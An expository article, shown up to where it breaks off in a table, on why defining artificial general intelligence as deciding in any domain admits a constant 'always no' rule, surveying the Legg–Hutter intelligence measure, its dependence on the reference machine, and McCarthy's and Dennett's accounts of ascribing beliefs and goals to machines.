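# Defining artificial general intelligence without counting every decision procedure

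## What the problem is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system with general intelligence, unlike narrow AI, which can do only one task, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Several companies say they aim to build AGI, and forecasters publish predictions of when it will arrive, but researchers have not agreed on what "general" means.

Defining an AGI as a system that can make decisions in any domain is over-inclusive, meaning that it covers things the definition's author wanted to keep out. For example, a rule that answers "no" to everything would count as an AGI.

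### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which is about how molecular manufacturing and advanced AI might set off an arms race. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could take a person's place in nearly any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle. He did not require these systems to be conscious.

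The phrase then appeared again, apparently independently of Gubrud. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI, provisionally titled "Real AI". He thought that title too controversial and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked that term because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed dismissive of programs as good as the chess computer Deep Blue, and because the philosopher John Searle had used "strong AI" in a different sense, concerning whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel was not entirely happy with "general" either, since no real-world intelligence will ever be totally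 general.

In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that this body of work had no name and that they were now giving it one. In the opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel describe the goal as a program that "can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of different domains", and that controls itself autonomously, with its own thoughts, feelings, strengths and weaknesses. To solve a problem, a program has to get it right, and "a variety" is much less than "all". Replacing "solve" with "decide" and "a variety" with "any" would make the definition much weaker, even though it would sound bolder and more precise.

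### The simplest definition, and why "always no" meets it

The changed wording defines an AGI as a system that can decide in any domain. This is attractive partly because one verb covers every field: a diagnosis, a chess move and a loan approval are all decisions. Observers can also see decisions without examining the system's internals. Some published wordings are close to this one. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, describes generality as an agent's ability to operate across different contexts and tasks. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) finds that the idea of a performance shown through agency underlies several definitions of general intelligence.

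This section uses standard vocabulary, which Majumdar (2026) defines formally in *The Relativity of AGI*. An environment is whatever receives the system's actions and returns observations, including any reward. The history, *h*, is the record of observations and actions so far. A policy maps every history to what the system does next. Majumdar writes *A*(*a* | *h*) for the probability that agent *A* takes action *a* after history *h*. A decision procedure, in the wide sense used here, is any rule that returns a choice for each input, so every policy is one. Logicians use the term more strictly, for an algorithm that settles a yes-or-no question correctly in every case. A rule is computable if a computer program can carry it out.

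Now take the policy that answers "no" whatever has happened before. In symbols, *A*("no" | *h*) = 1 for every *h*.

1. Choose a domain, say medicine, and put a question from it: should this patient have the operation?
2. The policy covers every history, this one included, so it returns a choice: no.
3. Step 2 made no use of any fact about medicine. The same step therefore works for a question about contract law, or bridge design, or whether White should castle.
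4. So the rule returns a decision in every domain, and the definition asks for nothing else. The rule is an AGI.

It is computable too, in a single line of code.

"No" is not a legal move in chess, but the rule "take the first option on the list" returns a choice in any environment that offers at least one option. A rule that weighs nothing perhaps does not really decide, but saying so adds a condition that the definition left out. Philosophers disagree about whether a system must weigh options internally or whether fitting behaviour is enough.

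The definition excludes very little. Ten yes-or-no questions allow 2^10, or 1,024, different sets of answers, and a system that produces any of them has decided all ten questions, even if every answer is wrong. A careful doctor who declines to give a verdict outside her specialty looks less general on this test than a rule that returns "no" for everyone.

In Majumdar's formalism, a task is a pair, (*E*, *U*), where *E* is an environment and *U* is a function that scores the completed history. The definition by decisions covers every *E* but omits *U*. Without a score, no decision is better than any other, so the constant rule cannot do badly.

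### Two senses of "general"

"General" can mean that a system accepts any input, or that it handles any input intelligently. The constant rule, which gives the same output for every input, is general in the first sense but has no intelligence. People easily confuse the two senses, probably because they tend to go together in humans. Someone who can take a question about tax usually understands at least a little of it.

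The General Problem Solver, an early AI program, repeatedly split a goal into subgoals until simple rules of thumb could achieve them. In form, this method suits almost any goal, but Pennachin and Goertzel write that in practice the program managed simple puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, and that its rigidity limited the kinds of problem it could handle.

Requiring intelligent handling of every task does not fix the definition, as Majumdar shows. A rich enough class of tasks includes the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop on a given input. No algorithm answers this correctly in every case, so no system can solve every task unless one weakens "solve", as he puts it, "to the point of vacuity". For example, the constant rule that always answers "no" is right about the programs that run forever and wrong about all the others. It is a decision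 procedure in the wide sense, even though the halting problem provably has none in the logician's sense. Majumdar adds that narrowing the class of tasks until success becomes possible does not preserve universality, because the choice of tasks then provides all the substance of the definition.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar verdict more briefly, rejecting as infeasible any definition whose scope is anything computable. This objection is fair if the system must do well across that scope. But if the system only has to respond, the scope is entirely feasible, and the problem is that the definition is too easy to meet.

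A usable definition therefore has to require some quality over some range of tasks, and that range can come in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to a bare split between narrow and general, and propose five levels based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. Mastery is essential because a scale that counted tasks merely answered would put the constant rule, which gives every task the same answer, at the top.

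Universality in Alan Turing's sense is another possible criterion for generality, but it would count an ordinary laptop as an AGI. In 1936 Turing described a machine that can reproduce the behaviour of any other computing machine, given a description of it. A laptop can do the same, apart from its limited memory. Most computer scientists also accept the Church–Turing thesis, that such a machine can carry out anything a step-by-step method can calculate; Pennachin and Goertzel name the physicist Roger Penrose as a well-known exception among scientists. If human thinking is calculable in this way, a big enough laptop could in principle run a program that matches it. But a laptop is universal whatever program it runs, even one that only prints "no". Its universality concerns what it *could* do if somebody supplied the right program, and the difficulty is finding that program.

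### Six test systems

Definitions are easier to compare on specific cases than in the abstract. The first case is the constant rule, which gives the same output whatever the input. A definition of artificial general intelligence has to exclude this rule, because the term would no longer be useful if it applied here.

A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off. It makes good decisions within that job, but most people would not call it generally intelligent, because it does only one thing. A definition based on decisions seems to exclude it only because it cannot take in questions from other domains, such as law. An engineer could remove that limit by attaching a converter that turns any sentence into a voltage. The thermostat would then return "on" or "off" for questions in every domain, including contracts and chess positions, without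 having learned anything about any of them.

A hypothetical table could hold an expert's reply to every question up to a fixed length and give the reply "no" to anything longer. With 26 letters and a space, and a limit of 100 characters, it would need more than 10^143 entries. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so the table is purely a thought experiment. Someone who judges intelligence by answers has little reason to exclude it, but someone who asks where the answers came from will say that the experts did all the thinking beforehand. Philosophers have built a well-known argument on that reaction.

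The fourth system is a real one, a trained language model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) no longer change. It can use what a person types during a conversation but learns nothing lasting from it. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, some computer scientists have argued that large language models already amount to AGI. The argument for counting such a model is the breadth and quality of what it does. Critics can object that it has stopped learning or that it fails on unfamiliar problems. This is the case with practical stakes, so a definition that gives no clear answer on it is of limited use.

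A beginner that decides badly but improves is the opposite case from the table. Suppose a program loses its first hundred games, misreads its first hundred contracts, and gets steadily better at both. Its record so far is hopeless, but many people would still want the definition to include it, or at least want to call it intelligent, because it improves. Pennachin and Goertzel lean this way, holding that only a system capable of learning can achieve intelligence.

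The last example is a human adult with poor judgment, who trusts swindlers and bets the rent money. She is included to identify definitions that require too much. She is not artificial, so the question is only whether she meets a definition's standard for *general intelligence*. Nearly everyone would say that she must, since human beings are the standard example of general intelligence and lapses of judgment are ordinary in them. Pennachin and Goertzel point out that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract and do much better when the same problem comes in a familiar social setting.

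The definition based on decisions includes all six, once the thermostat has its converter. Most people would exclude the first two, include the last, and disagree about the other three.

### Three repairs

The many proposals for tightening the definition can be sorted into three groups. The first requires that the decisions be good by some standard, such as reaching goals (as in the measure devised by Legg and Marcus Hutter), matching skilled people or fitting the facts. The second requires that the system learn the knowledge behind its decisions from its own experience rather than receive it from its designer. The third requires that what the system learns on some tasks help it with tasks for which nobody prepared it.

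Each of these excludes the constant rule, which is easy to do, but they disagree on harder cases. The table of expert replies gives excellent answers without having learned anything, while the beginner still gives poor answers after learning a good deal. A bundle of specialist programs raises a different difficulty. MIRI's *What is AGI?*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a "Kludge AI" that joins many of the best narrow programs and is superhuman at a few tasks but terrible at most. The post does not count it as generally intelligent, partly because it would not necessarily carry learning from one domain to another. That would remain true even if every program in the bundle had learned its own task from experience.

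A writer can adopt more than one repair. Pennachin and Goertzel's list of what an AGI should have includes the ability to solve problems across domains as a human can, learn from its environment and from teachers, and get better at new types of problem with experience. The list combines all three repairs, but leaves open which of these abilities a system could lack and still count as an AGI.

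## Grading a system's decisions by their results

The least restrictive fix is to keep admitting every policy, including one that always answers "no", and to rank policies by a score for how well they do. A thermostat then gets a low score, and nobody has to settle whether it really decides anything.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, make a strong case for judging systems by their behaviour alone. Machines can have bodies, senses and surroundings quite unlike ours, so we will misjudge many of them if we look for human signs of thought. Human intelligence tests include memory and arithmetic tasks that are trivial for any computer. Results can be compared even between systems that have nothing else in common. Some critics also require understanding, creativity or consciousness. If one of these properties changes how well a system performs somewhere, a broad enough score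 will reflect the difference. If it has no measurable effect, it does not matter for building powerful and flexible machines, which is Legg and Hutter's goal. They do not deny that such properties exist, and their argument has less force for someone with a different goal, such as deciding whether to hold a system responsible for what it does.

### The measure

Legg and Hutter collected expert definitions of human intelligence and condensed them into the idea that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To express this mathematically, they needed a way to give an agent a goal, and they borrowed one from animal training. An experimenter can't tell a rat to solve a maze, so they reward it with food when it does the right thing. Similarly, each environment sends the agent a number, the reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much of it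 as possible. One environment may reward winning a game and another solving a puzzle, so this single goal covers very different tasks.

One of their examples is a guessing game. Two coins are tossed each round, and the player wins a dollar for correctly guessing how many land heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds, so a constant rule can be optimal for a particular game. But if each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in 81% of rounds and exactly one head in only 18%. A player who keeps track of the results will switch to "two", while a player following the constant rule will keep guessing "one".

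The measure adds up an agent's results over all environments, giving each a weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.
- π is the agent's policy. The formula puts no condition on the agent's inner workings.
- μ is an environment, which may respond to the agent's actions partly by chance.
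- E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. Coin-tossing belongs in it, because a program can calculate the odds even though it cannot predict the toss.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program for μ on a chosen universal machine, called the reference machine. The general name for this quantity is Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has a low value because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string almost always has a high one.
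- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program length halves it.

The cap on total reward replaces the more familiar method of discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor such as 0.95 for each step of delay. An agent with that factor plans only about 20 steps ahead, and for any such limit, there is some task that requires planning further ahead.

The weights are necessary because nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the polynomial 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Under this weighting, an agent that prefers simple explanations does well on average.

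An intelligent system will not do well every time. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to twenty $10 notes, one after another, and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for saying "yes" and loses it for saying "no", so any sensible player soon says "yes" every time. But the player does not know that he will be shot if he says "yes" in the thirteenth round, so the sensible player dies and a rule that always answers "no" survives. Legg and Hutter think "yes" was still the intelligent answer given what the player knew, so a measure of intelligence should reward choices that can be expected to work, regardless of the occasional fluke.

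For simple agents the formula gives a plausible order. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, since it excels in only one fairly complex environment and is useless in the rest. An agent that records which action brought reward after which observation, and repeats the best one 90% of the time, scores higher than both because nearly every environment has some regularity it can exploit. An agent whose records go back two steps scores higher still. It can learn to alternate between two actions in an environment that rewards only a change of action, where an agent that always repeats the same action would get no reward. Legg and Hutter leave open where a human would rank. Much of the brain is specialised for human senses, so they suspect that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

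The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined earlier. AIXI takes the measure's weights as its initial probabilities for which environment it is in, revises them as evidence comes in, and always chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Neither AIXI nor the measure is computable, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes in its restatement. Legg and Hutter accept this because they think a definition should capture the concept and leave approximation to practical tests.

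### A ten-step example

An invented example shows how the weights affect the ranking. In each of three environments, an agent takes ten steps, choosing action 0 or 1 at each step and receiving a reward of either 0.1 or 0. A learner tries 1 first and continues with it only if it is rewarded; otherwise it switches to 0 permanently. A fixed rule always chooses 0.

| Environment | What pays | Learner earns | Fixed rule earns |
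|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Action 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Action 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | Action 0, until the first 1; after that, nothing | 0 | 1.0 |

The learner wastes one step in environment 1 and ruins itself with its first move in environment 3.

Suppose the shortest programs for these environments are 2, 2 and 5 bits long on one reference machine, so the weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/32. The learner scores 0.225 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.475, and the fixed rule scores 0.25 + 0 + 0.031 = 0.281. On another machine the lengths are 3, 3 and 1, so the weights are 1/8, 1/8 and 1/2. The learner then scores 0.1125 + 0.125 + 0 = 0.2375, and the fixed rule scores 0.125 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.625.

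A much smaller change can also reverse the order. If all three programs are 2 bits long, the fixed rule leads by 0.5 to 0.475, but lengthening the third by one bit puts the learner ahead by 0.475 to 0.375.

This example illustrates the point but does not prove it, because the program lengths are made up and the real measure sums over infinitely many environments, which might together outweigh the third one. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proves that a machine can favour one environment to this extent. The proof starts with an ordinary universal machine and any environment, and builds a new machine from them. The new machine runs the chosen environment when its program is the single digit 1, runs nothing when the program starts with one to ten zeros followed by a 1, and, after eleven zeros, treats whatever follows as a program for the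 old machine. It is still universal, because it can run every old program with eleven extra bits added. But the favoured environment now has K = 1 and a weight of 1/2, while all the others together weigh less than a thousandth. If the favoured environment is the third one in the table, the fixed rule scores at least 0.5 and the learner less than 0.001.

The choice of machine matters here because K is in an exponent, even though mathematicians often treat the choice as unimportant because it alters K by no more than a constant, whatever the environment. A difference of four bits, as for environment 3 in the example, multiplies a weight by 16.

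### Why no policy loses everywhere

Pareto optimality is a way to compare policies without assigning weights to environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, so theAIXI result does not distinguish it from other policies.

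For the rule that always answers "no", the idea of the proof runs as follows.

1. Suppose that some rival does at least as well as the rule in every environment and better in one.
2. The two must differ somewhere, so there is a finite history after which the rule answers "no" and the rival does something else.
3. Construct an environment that reproduces this history and then pays the maximum reward for ever if the next answer is "no", and nothing for ever if it is anything else.
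4. A program can run this environment, since it has to store only one finite history and one action. The environment therefore belongs to the set.
5. The rule beats the rival there, which contradicts step 1.

Leike and Hutter call these constructions "buddy environments", and every policy has its own. In the ten-step example, environment 2 keeps the fixed rule from dominating the learner, and environments 1 and 3 keep the learner from dominating the fixed rule. Excluding complicated environments would not help much, because buddy environments need only a finite number of internal states.

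The theorem means that a comparison without weights never rules out any policy. Some policies can still be better than others, but their ranking depends entirely on the weights, which come from the reference machine.

Leike and Hutter also show how far a bad machine can distort the result. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, they construct a machine that gives most of the weight to one environment. This environment behaves exactly like the usual mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the policy. After a single departure, it gives no reward ever again, which they call going to hell. AIXI with these starting probabilities follows the policy unless the policy's expected future reward is already very low. It never discovers its mistake, because while it follows the policy, the evidence is the same whether or not the penalty is real.

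On a suitable machine, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter give "do nothing" as an example. An AIXI built on one machine can also score close to the minimum on another. If its task is to predict a series of bits, it may keep following a policy that gets one bit in three right, when tossing a coin would get half right.

Prediction alone does not normally have this problem, because a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so a bad starting assumption causes only a limited number of errors. An agent that acts sees only the consequences of what it does, and may never try the action that would correct a bad assumption. Hutter, who had helped to devise both the intelligence score and AIXI, concludes with Leike that the score is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory, though it may still serve as a gold standard.

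### What happens with equal weights

Giving all environments equal weight, which may seem fairer than choosing weights arbitrarily, can give every agent the same score. Equal weighting is possible only for a finite set of environments. Hibbard studied such a case by replacing computer programs with machines that have a fixed number of states, giving equal weight to all machines of the same size, and requiring that no machine ever return to a state it has left. Every agent then scores the average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, a brilliant learner, a random agent and a rule that always says "no" all score 0.5.

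For every environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, the set contains another that is identical except that it gives 0 at that point. The agent meets the state only once, so it behaves identically in both environments until then and cannot know which one it is in. It misses in one environment any reward it gains in the other. In such a set, the past doesn't help to predict the future, so learning is worthless.

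This is a version of David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem, according to which all optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over all finite problems. Legg and Hutter had already answered critics who used that theorem against them by pointing out that it assumes equal weights, while theirs are unequal. Their answer is correct and compatible with Hibbard's result, but it implies that their measure distinguishes agents only because the weights favour some worlds over others. Hibbard admits that the condition about states may look artificial, but argues that the physical universe meets it because some irreversible process is always going on somewhere.

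He also doubts that Occam's razor justifies these particular weights. The razor is a rule for preferring the shortest explanation that fits, so it applies to answers, but the measure uses programs as questions. Longer programs are harder questions, which arguably should count for more. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the related objection that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at 100 or below. As Hibbard recognises, some tilt of this kind is unavoidable when an infinite set has a finite total weight, but the score still reflects a narrower range of environments than the phrase "a wide range of environments" suggests.

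### Looking for a natural machine

Defenders of the measure can reply that the troublesome machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine, and reported that natural choices of machine did not change the ranking of their simple agents much. Legg and Joel Veness later tested the idea in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), using random programs from a simple universal machine as environments. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and small changes to the machine made no qualitative difference. They call this a single data point, but were somewhat encouraged because it was the first and only machine they tried. Hibbard himself later allowed, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), that a criterion such as the fewest internal states might be useful for choosing a machine.

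So far nobody has found a criterion that settles the matter. Markus Müller tried to derive a natural weighting of universal machines from how easily they simulate each other, but proved that no such weighting exists. Another proposal is to accept only machines that can simulate a standard machine, and be simulated by it, using short translation programs. Leike and Hutter object that this merely moves the choice to the standard machine. Their figures also suggest that a limit on translation length might not exclude a machine that makes AIXI keep to a policy, such as "always no", whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward. Such a machine needs at most ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. Translation in the other direction takes little more than a description of the policy, and "always no" has a very short description.

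Symmetry is a more promising condition, at least for the constant rule. In *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, Alexander and Pedersen allow rewards from −1 to 1 and give every environment a mirror image, in which each reward changes sign. A machine is symmetric if every environment has the same complexity as its mirror image. Alexander and Hutter had shown that such machines exist. They had also shown that an agent that ignores its rewards scores 0 on all of them, because it loses in each mirror image what it gains in the original. The rule that always says "no" ignores its rewards, so it scores 0 on every symmetric machine.

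If each reply depended only on the question, a table of expert replies would do badly in environments that punish correct answers, because it would go on giving them. Legg and Hutter say they would not mind if a high-scoring agent turned out to be a gigantic table, but such a table would have to respond to rewards as well as questions.

Symmetry does not determine the ranking of agents that do respond to rewards, and it produces ties that look wrong. Alexander and Pedersen describe a "Garden of Eden" in which taking a forbidden action even once forfeits everything. They design a machine on which only this environment affects the scores of agents that ignore rewards. Such an agent scores 0 whether it has a 1% or a 99% chance of taking the forbidden action each turn, because over infinitely many turns it is certain to take it. They solve this by measuring intelligence with hyperreal numbers,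 which include infinitely small quantities.

### Restricting the environments

Another reply is to exclude the environments that cause the trouble. Leike and Hutter note that ergodic Markov decision processes are an important exception to their results. In these environments, roughly, the agent can always get back to where it was, so no mistake is permanent. If the agent also looks further and further ahead, its performance approaches the best possible, whatever its starting probabilities.

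The ten-step example shows why if we remove environment 3, the only one with a permanent penalty. In environment 1, the learner wastes one step and so loses a tenth of the available reward over ten steps, but only a thousandth over a thousand. A long enough run therefore puts the learner ahead, however unequal the weights on environments 1 and 2. But the restricted class leaves out every situation in which a mistake is final, and there are many of these in real life.

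Changing the agent does not remove the need to restrict the class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists bad starting probabilities as a weakness of AIXI and recommends adding exploration, for instance by Thompson sampling. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts on it for a while. Exploration improves the agent, but the score of the constant rule still depends on the machine.

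Hibbard prefers to restrict the programs. He would write environments in an ordinary programming language, set upper and lower limits on their length, and use numbers for observations and actions. The lower limit stops a few tiny environments from dominating the score. Using numbers makes the environments resemble the physical world, where similar situations tend to have similar outcomes and an agent can learn from the resemblance. He offers this only as a good candidate. The measure no longer covers all computable environments, and it explicitly builds in features of our world, which supports Majumdar's point that the choice of tasks gives the definition its substance.

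### Degrees instead of membership

*From AGI to ASI* describes the measure as a continuous score that in principle improves with more computing power and data, given the right algorithms. The constant rule can therefore receive a score without being classed as AGI. This is a good answer to the objection that the definition includes too much, although anyone who wants to call some systems AGI must still choose a minimum score.

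Grading by results does not answer the objection about machines, because changing the machine can change the order of the agents as well as the distance between them. On some machines, the differences of degree nearly disappear. Leike and Hutter describe one that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where the first action leads to either full reward forever or none. Every deterministic policy then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, and the rule that always says "no" could score either way, depending on which first action is rewarded.

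### Results and the ordinary idea of intelligence

Even if everyone agreed on which machine to use, a score for results might not measure what people usually mean by intelligence. A child with no interest in a set of pattern puzzles may do badly on them without being any less bright. Legg and Hutter partly answer this by arguing that an agent with ability but no goal might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence, which would have no practical consequence. Their definition also leaves out how a system acquired its ability, which François Chollet's measure of skill acquisition is meant to account for.

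The definition also departs from ordinary usage by guaranteeing that intelligence is an advantage. People normally leave open whether being clever helps. A negotiator who can prove that he is too simple to cheat may win trust that a cleverer one cannot, and most people would say that he did better despite being less intelligent. But if intelligence means success across environments, and such cases are common enough, then he was the more intelligent of the two.

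A defender can reply that clever agents may do badly in particular environments, but could do badly on average only if someone had chosen the environments in a contrived way. Leike and Hutter's results weaken this reply, because the choice of reference machine can itself be contrived in this way. The defender might do better to concede that the ordinary idea of intelligence concerns processes such as planning and abstraction. An account of those processes could explain more than a score does, even if both ranked every possible agent in the same order. Two people could then agree on all the scores and still disagree about whether a fixed rule with a good score had judged anything.

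## Whether acting already counts as judging

Judgment is implicit when observers attribute it to a system from its behaviour alone, without finding that the system explicitly weighs options. If every system that acts has implicit judgment, requiring an AGI to exercise judgment does not exclude a rule that always answers "no".

One response is to deny that machines decide anything. *The Start Button Problem* describes a hypothetical automated car factory that runs once a person presses a button. When a part is missing, the robots improvise a substitute and finish a car that differs from the blueprint. On the paper's account, the robots did not decide to adapt, because they were executing a program that made them adaptable from the start. Living things, by contrast, can receive an input and choose not to respond.

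This excludes the constant rule, but it would also exclude a machine that outperformed every human expert if somebody had to switch it on. It therefore does little to distinguish good candidates for AGI from bad ones.

### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", took nearly the opposite view in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

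His simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it ("The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK") and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about who won the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heat is on, and he doesn't think we need to say that it understands the concept of "too cold".

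McCarthy admitted that nobody needs beliefs to explain a thermostat, and that he chose the example partly as a provocation. But he had found it useful at home to talk as if thermostats had beliefs. When his upstairs rooms were too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that they were cold, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. The cause was a stuck valve, but these questions had given him a short list of faults to check. Someone repairing a shared computer can likewise ask whether the system believes that a user's quota has run out.

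Searle found the idea that a thermostat has beliefs ridiculous. In a passage from his book *Minds, Brains, and Science*, reproduced in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalls asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed, and presents the answer as his favourite exaggerated claim on behalf of computers. His ridicule is justified if a belief must be the kind of thing a person has. But McCarthy ascribed mental qualities one at a time, and did not suppose that a machine with a few beliefs had a mind like ours.

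His view does not ascribe beliefs to everything. He prefers to ascribe the fewest beliefs that account for a thing's behaviour, so a stone has none. He also found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars, although they are more complex than thermostats. The constant rule, like the stone, should have no beliefs, because its answer never depends on anything it might have a belief about.

### The intentional stance

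The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2007) describes a similar idea, the intentional stance, in *Intentional Systems Theory*. It is the strategy of treating something as a rational agent whose beliefs and desires govern its choices. The physical stance predicts behaviour from the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. Someone playing against a chess program will usually do better with the intentional stance, by assuming that the program wants to win and can see an undefended queen.

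People readily talk about machines this way. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, gives the example of someone saying that a robotic vacuum cleaner wants to go to the kitchen. But the stance is justified only where it helps us predict behavior. According to the blog post *The Intentional Stance* (2014), Dennett would not extend it to his lectern, because attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern adds nothing to what we can already predict.

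The post objects that Dennett can't claim both that a system has beliefs because someone can successfully treat it as having them and that objective facts determine when that treatment is justified. His *True Believers* describes a similar opposition. Realists think that having a belief is like having a virus, a fact about what is inside a person, while interpretationists think it is more like having style.

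This matters for a definition of AGI because usefulness depends on who is predicting. McCarthy gives several reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when we have all its code. For example, we may not be able to observe its current state, and a simulation may run a billion times too slowly. These are limits on the observer, and an observer with a much faster computer might have no use for the beliefs. The same program would then count as exercising judgment for one observer but not for another.

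Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Saying that the animal wants food identifies something the cases have in common. A thermostat presumably fails this condition, because one mechanism explains why it closes the switch each time.

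### A reward for every policy

Treating a system as rational means finding a goal that its behaviour serves, and such a goal always exists. Take any policy π that returns one definite action for each history *h*, and define a reward that pays 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else:

R(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = π(*h*), and 0 otherwise.

The policy π receives the full reward at every step, so no other policy can do better. If π chooses partly at random, the reward can be set to 1 for every action that π has some chance of choosing.

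Suppose McCarthy's thermostat has a setting of 20 degrees, and the heating starts off. It then takes four readings:

| Reading | Thermostat's action | Reward for "on" | Reward for "off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | On | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | Leaves it on | 1 | 0 |
| 22 | Off | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | Leaves it off | 0 | 1 |

The thermostat earns 4 out of 4, while a rule that keeps the heating on throughout earns 2. The rewarded action is different at each of the two readings of 20 degrees, so the reward has to depend on the history as well as the current temperature.

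Suppose an electrician wires the thermostat backwards, so that it heats the room only when the room is already hot. If we swap the 1s and 0s in the table, the faulty thermostat also earns 4 out of 4. Similarly, the rule that always answers "no" earns the maximum reward if the reward is for answering "no". An observer could describe any mistake as success at some odd goal, so requiring a system to pursue a goal excludes nothing unless we restrict which goals count.

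These rewards are also useless for prediction, because we have to know what the policy does before we can write one down. A reader commenting on the forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* suggests requiring that a description of a system's goals also predict its behaviour in new situations. We can use "keep the room near 20 degrees" to predict what a working thermostat will do at 15 degrees, but we can't predict behaviour in new situations from a reward compiled from the four readings above.

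### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison between stances into a calculation. They accept that every physical system has both kinds of description. As a device, it responds to inputs according to a rule. As an agent, it chooses actions that serve a goal. Their test estimates which description better explains what the system did:

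1. List the possible device rules and give each a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Do the same for the possible goals. For each goal, work out the best actions, and allow for some errors.
3. Calculate how probable the observed actions are under each rule and each goal.
4. Take the weighted average for the rules, *D*, and for the goals, *G*.
5. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent as *G*/(*D* + *G*).

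One option is to halve a description's weight for each extra bit of length. This deals with the trivial reward, which has to include the policy and so is longer than the policy alone. If a policy takes 200 bits to write down, the trivial reward might take 210. Both descriptions predict the behaviour perfectly, but the device description gets 2^10, or 1,024, times as much weight. If a goal of only 50 bits predicted the same behaviour, the agent description would get 2^150 times as much weight as the device description.

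However, a device description can use the goal too. A program that works out the best action for a goal is itself a rule for turning inputs into outputs. If that program takes 30 bits, the system has a device description of 80 bits, and the agent description is favoured by only 2^30 to 1. Orseau and colleagues recognise this limit and consider weights that also penalise long computing times. But the penalty would then apply to the time devices spend planning and not to the time agents do, so "everything may look like an agent". To compensate, they suggest quartering a goal's weight for each extra bit instead of halving it.

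The test was tried on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. Its moves could be explained as those of a device, which chooses each move from its previous move and whatever is in front of it, or those of an agent, which heads for one of the balloons. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation, and a difference of 2.3 means odds of about 10 to 1.

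| Movement | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
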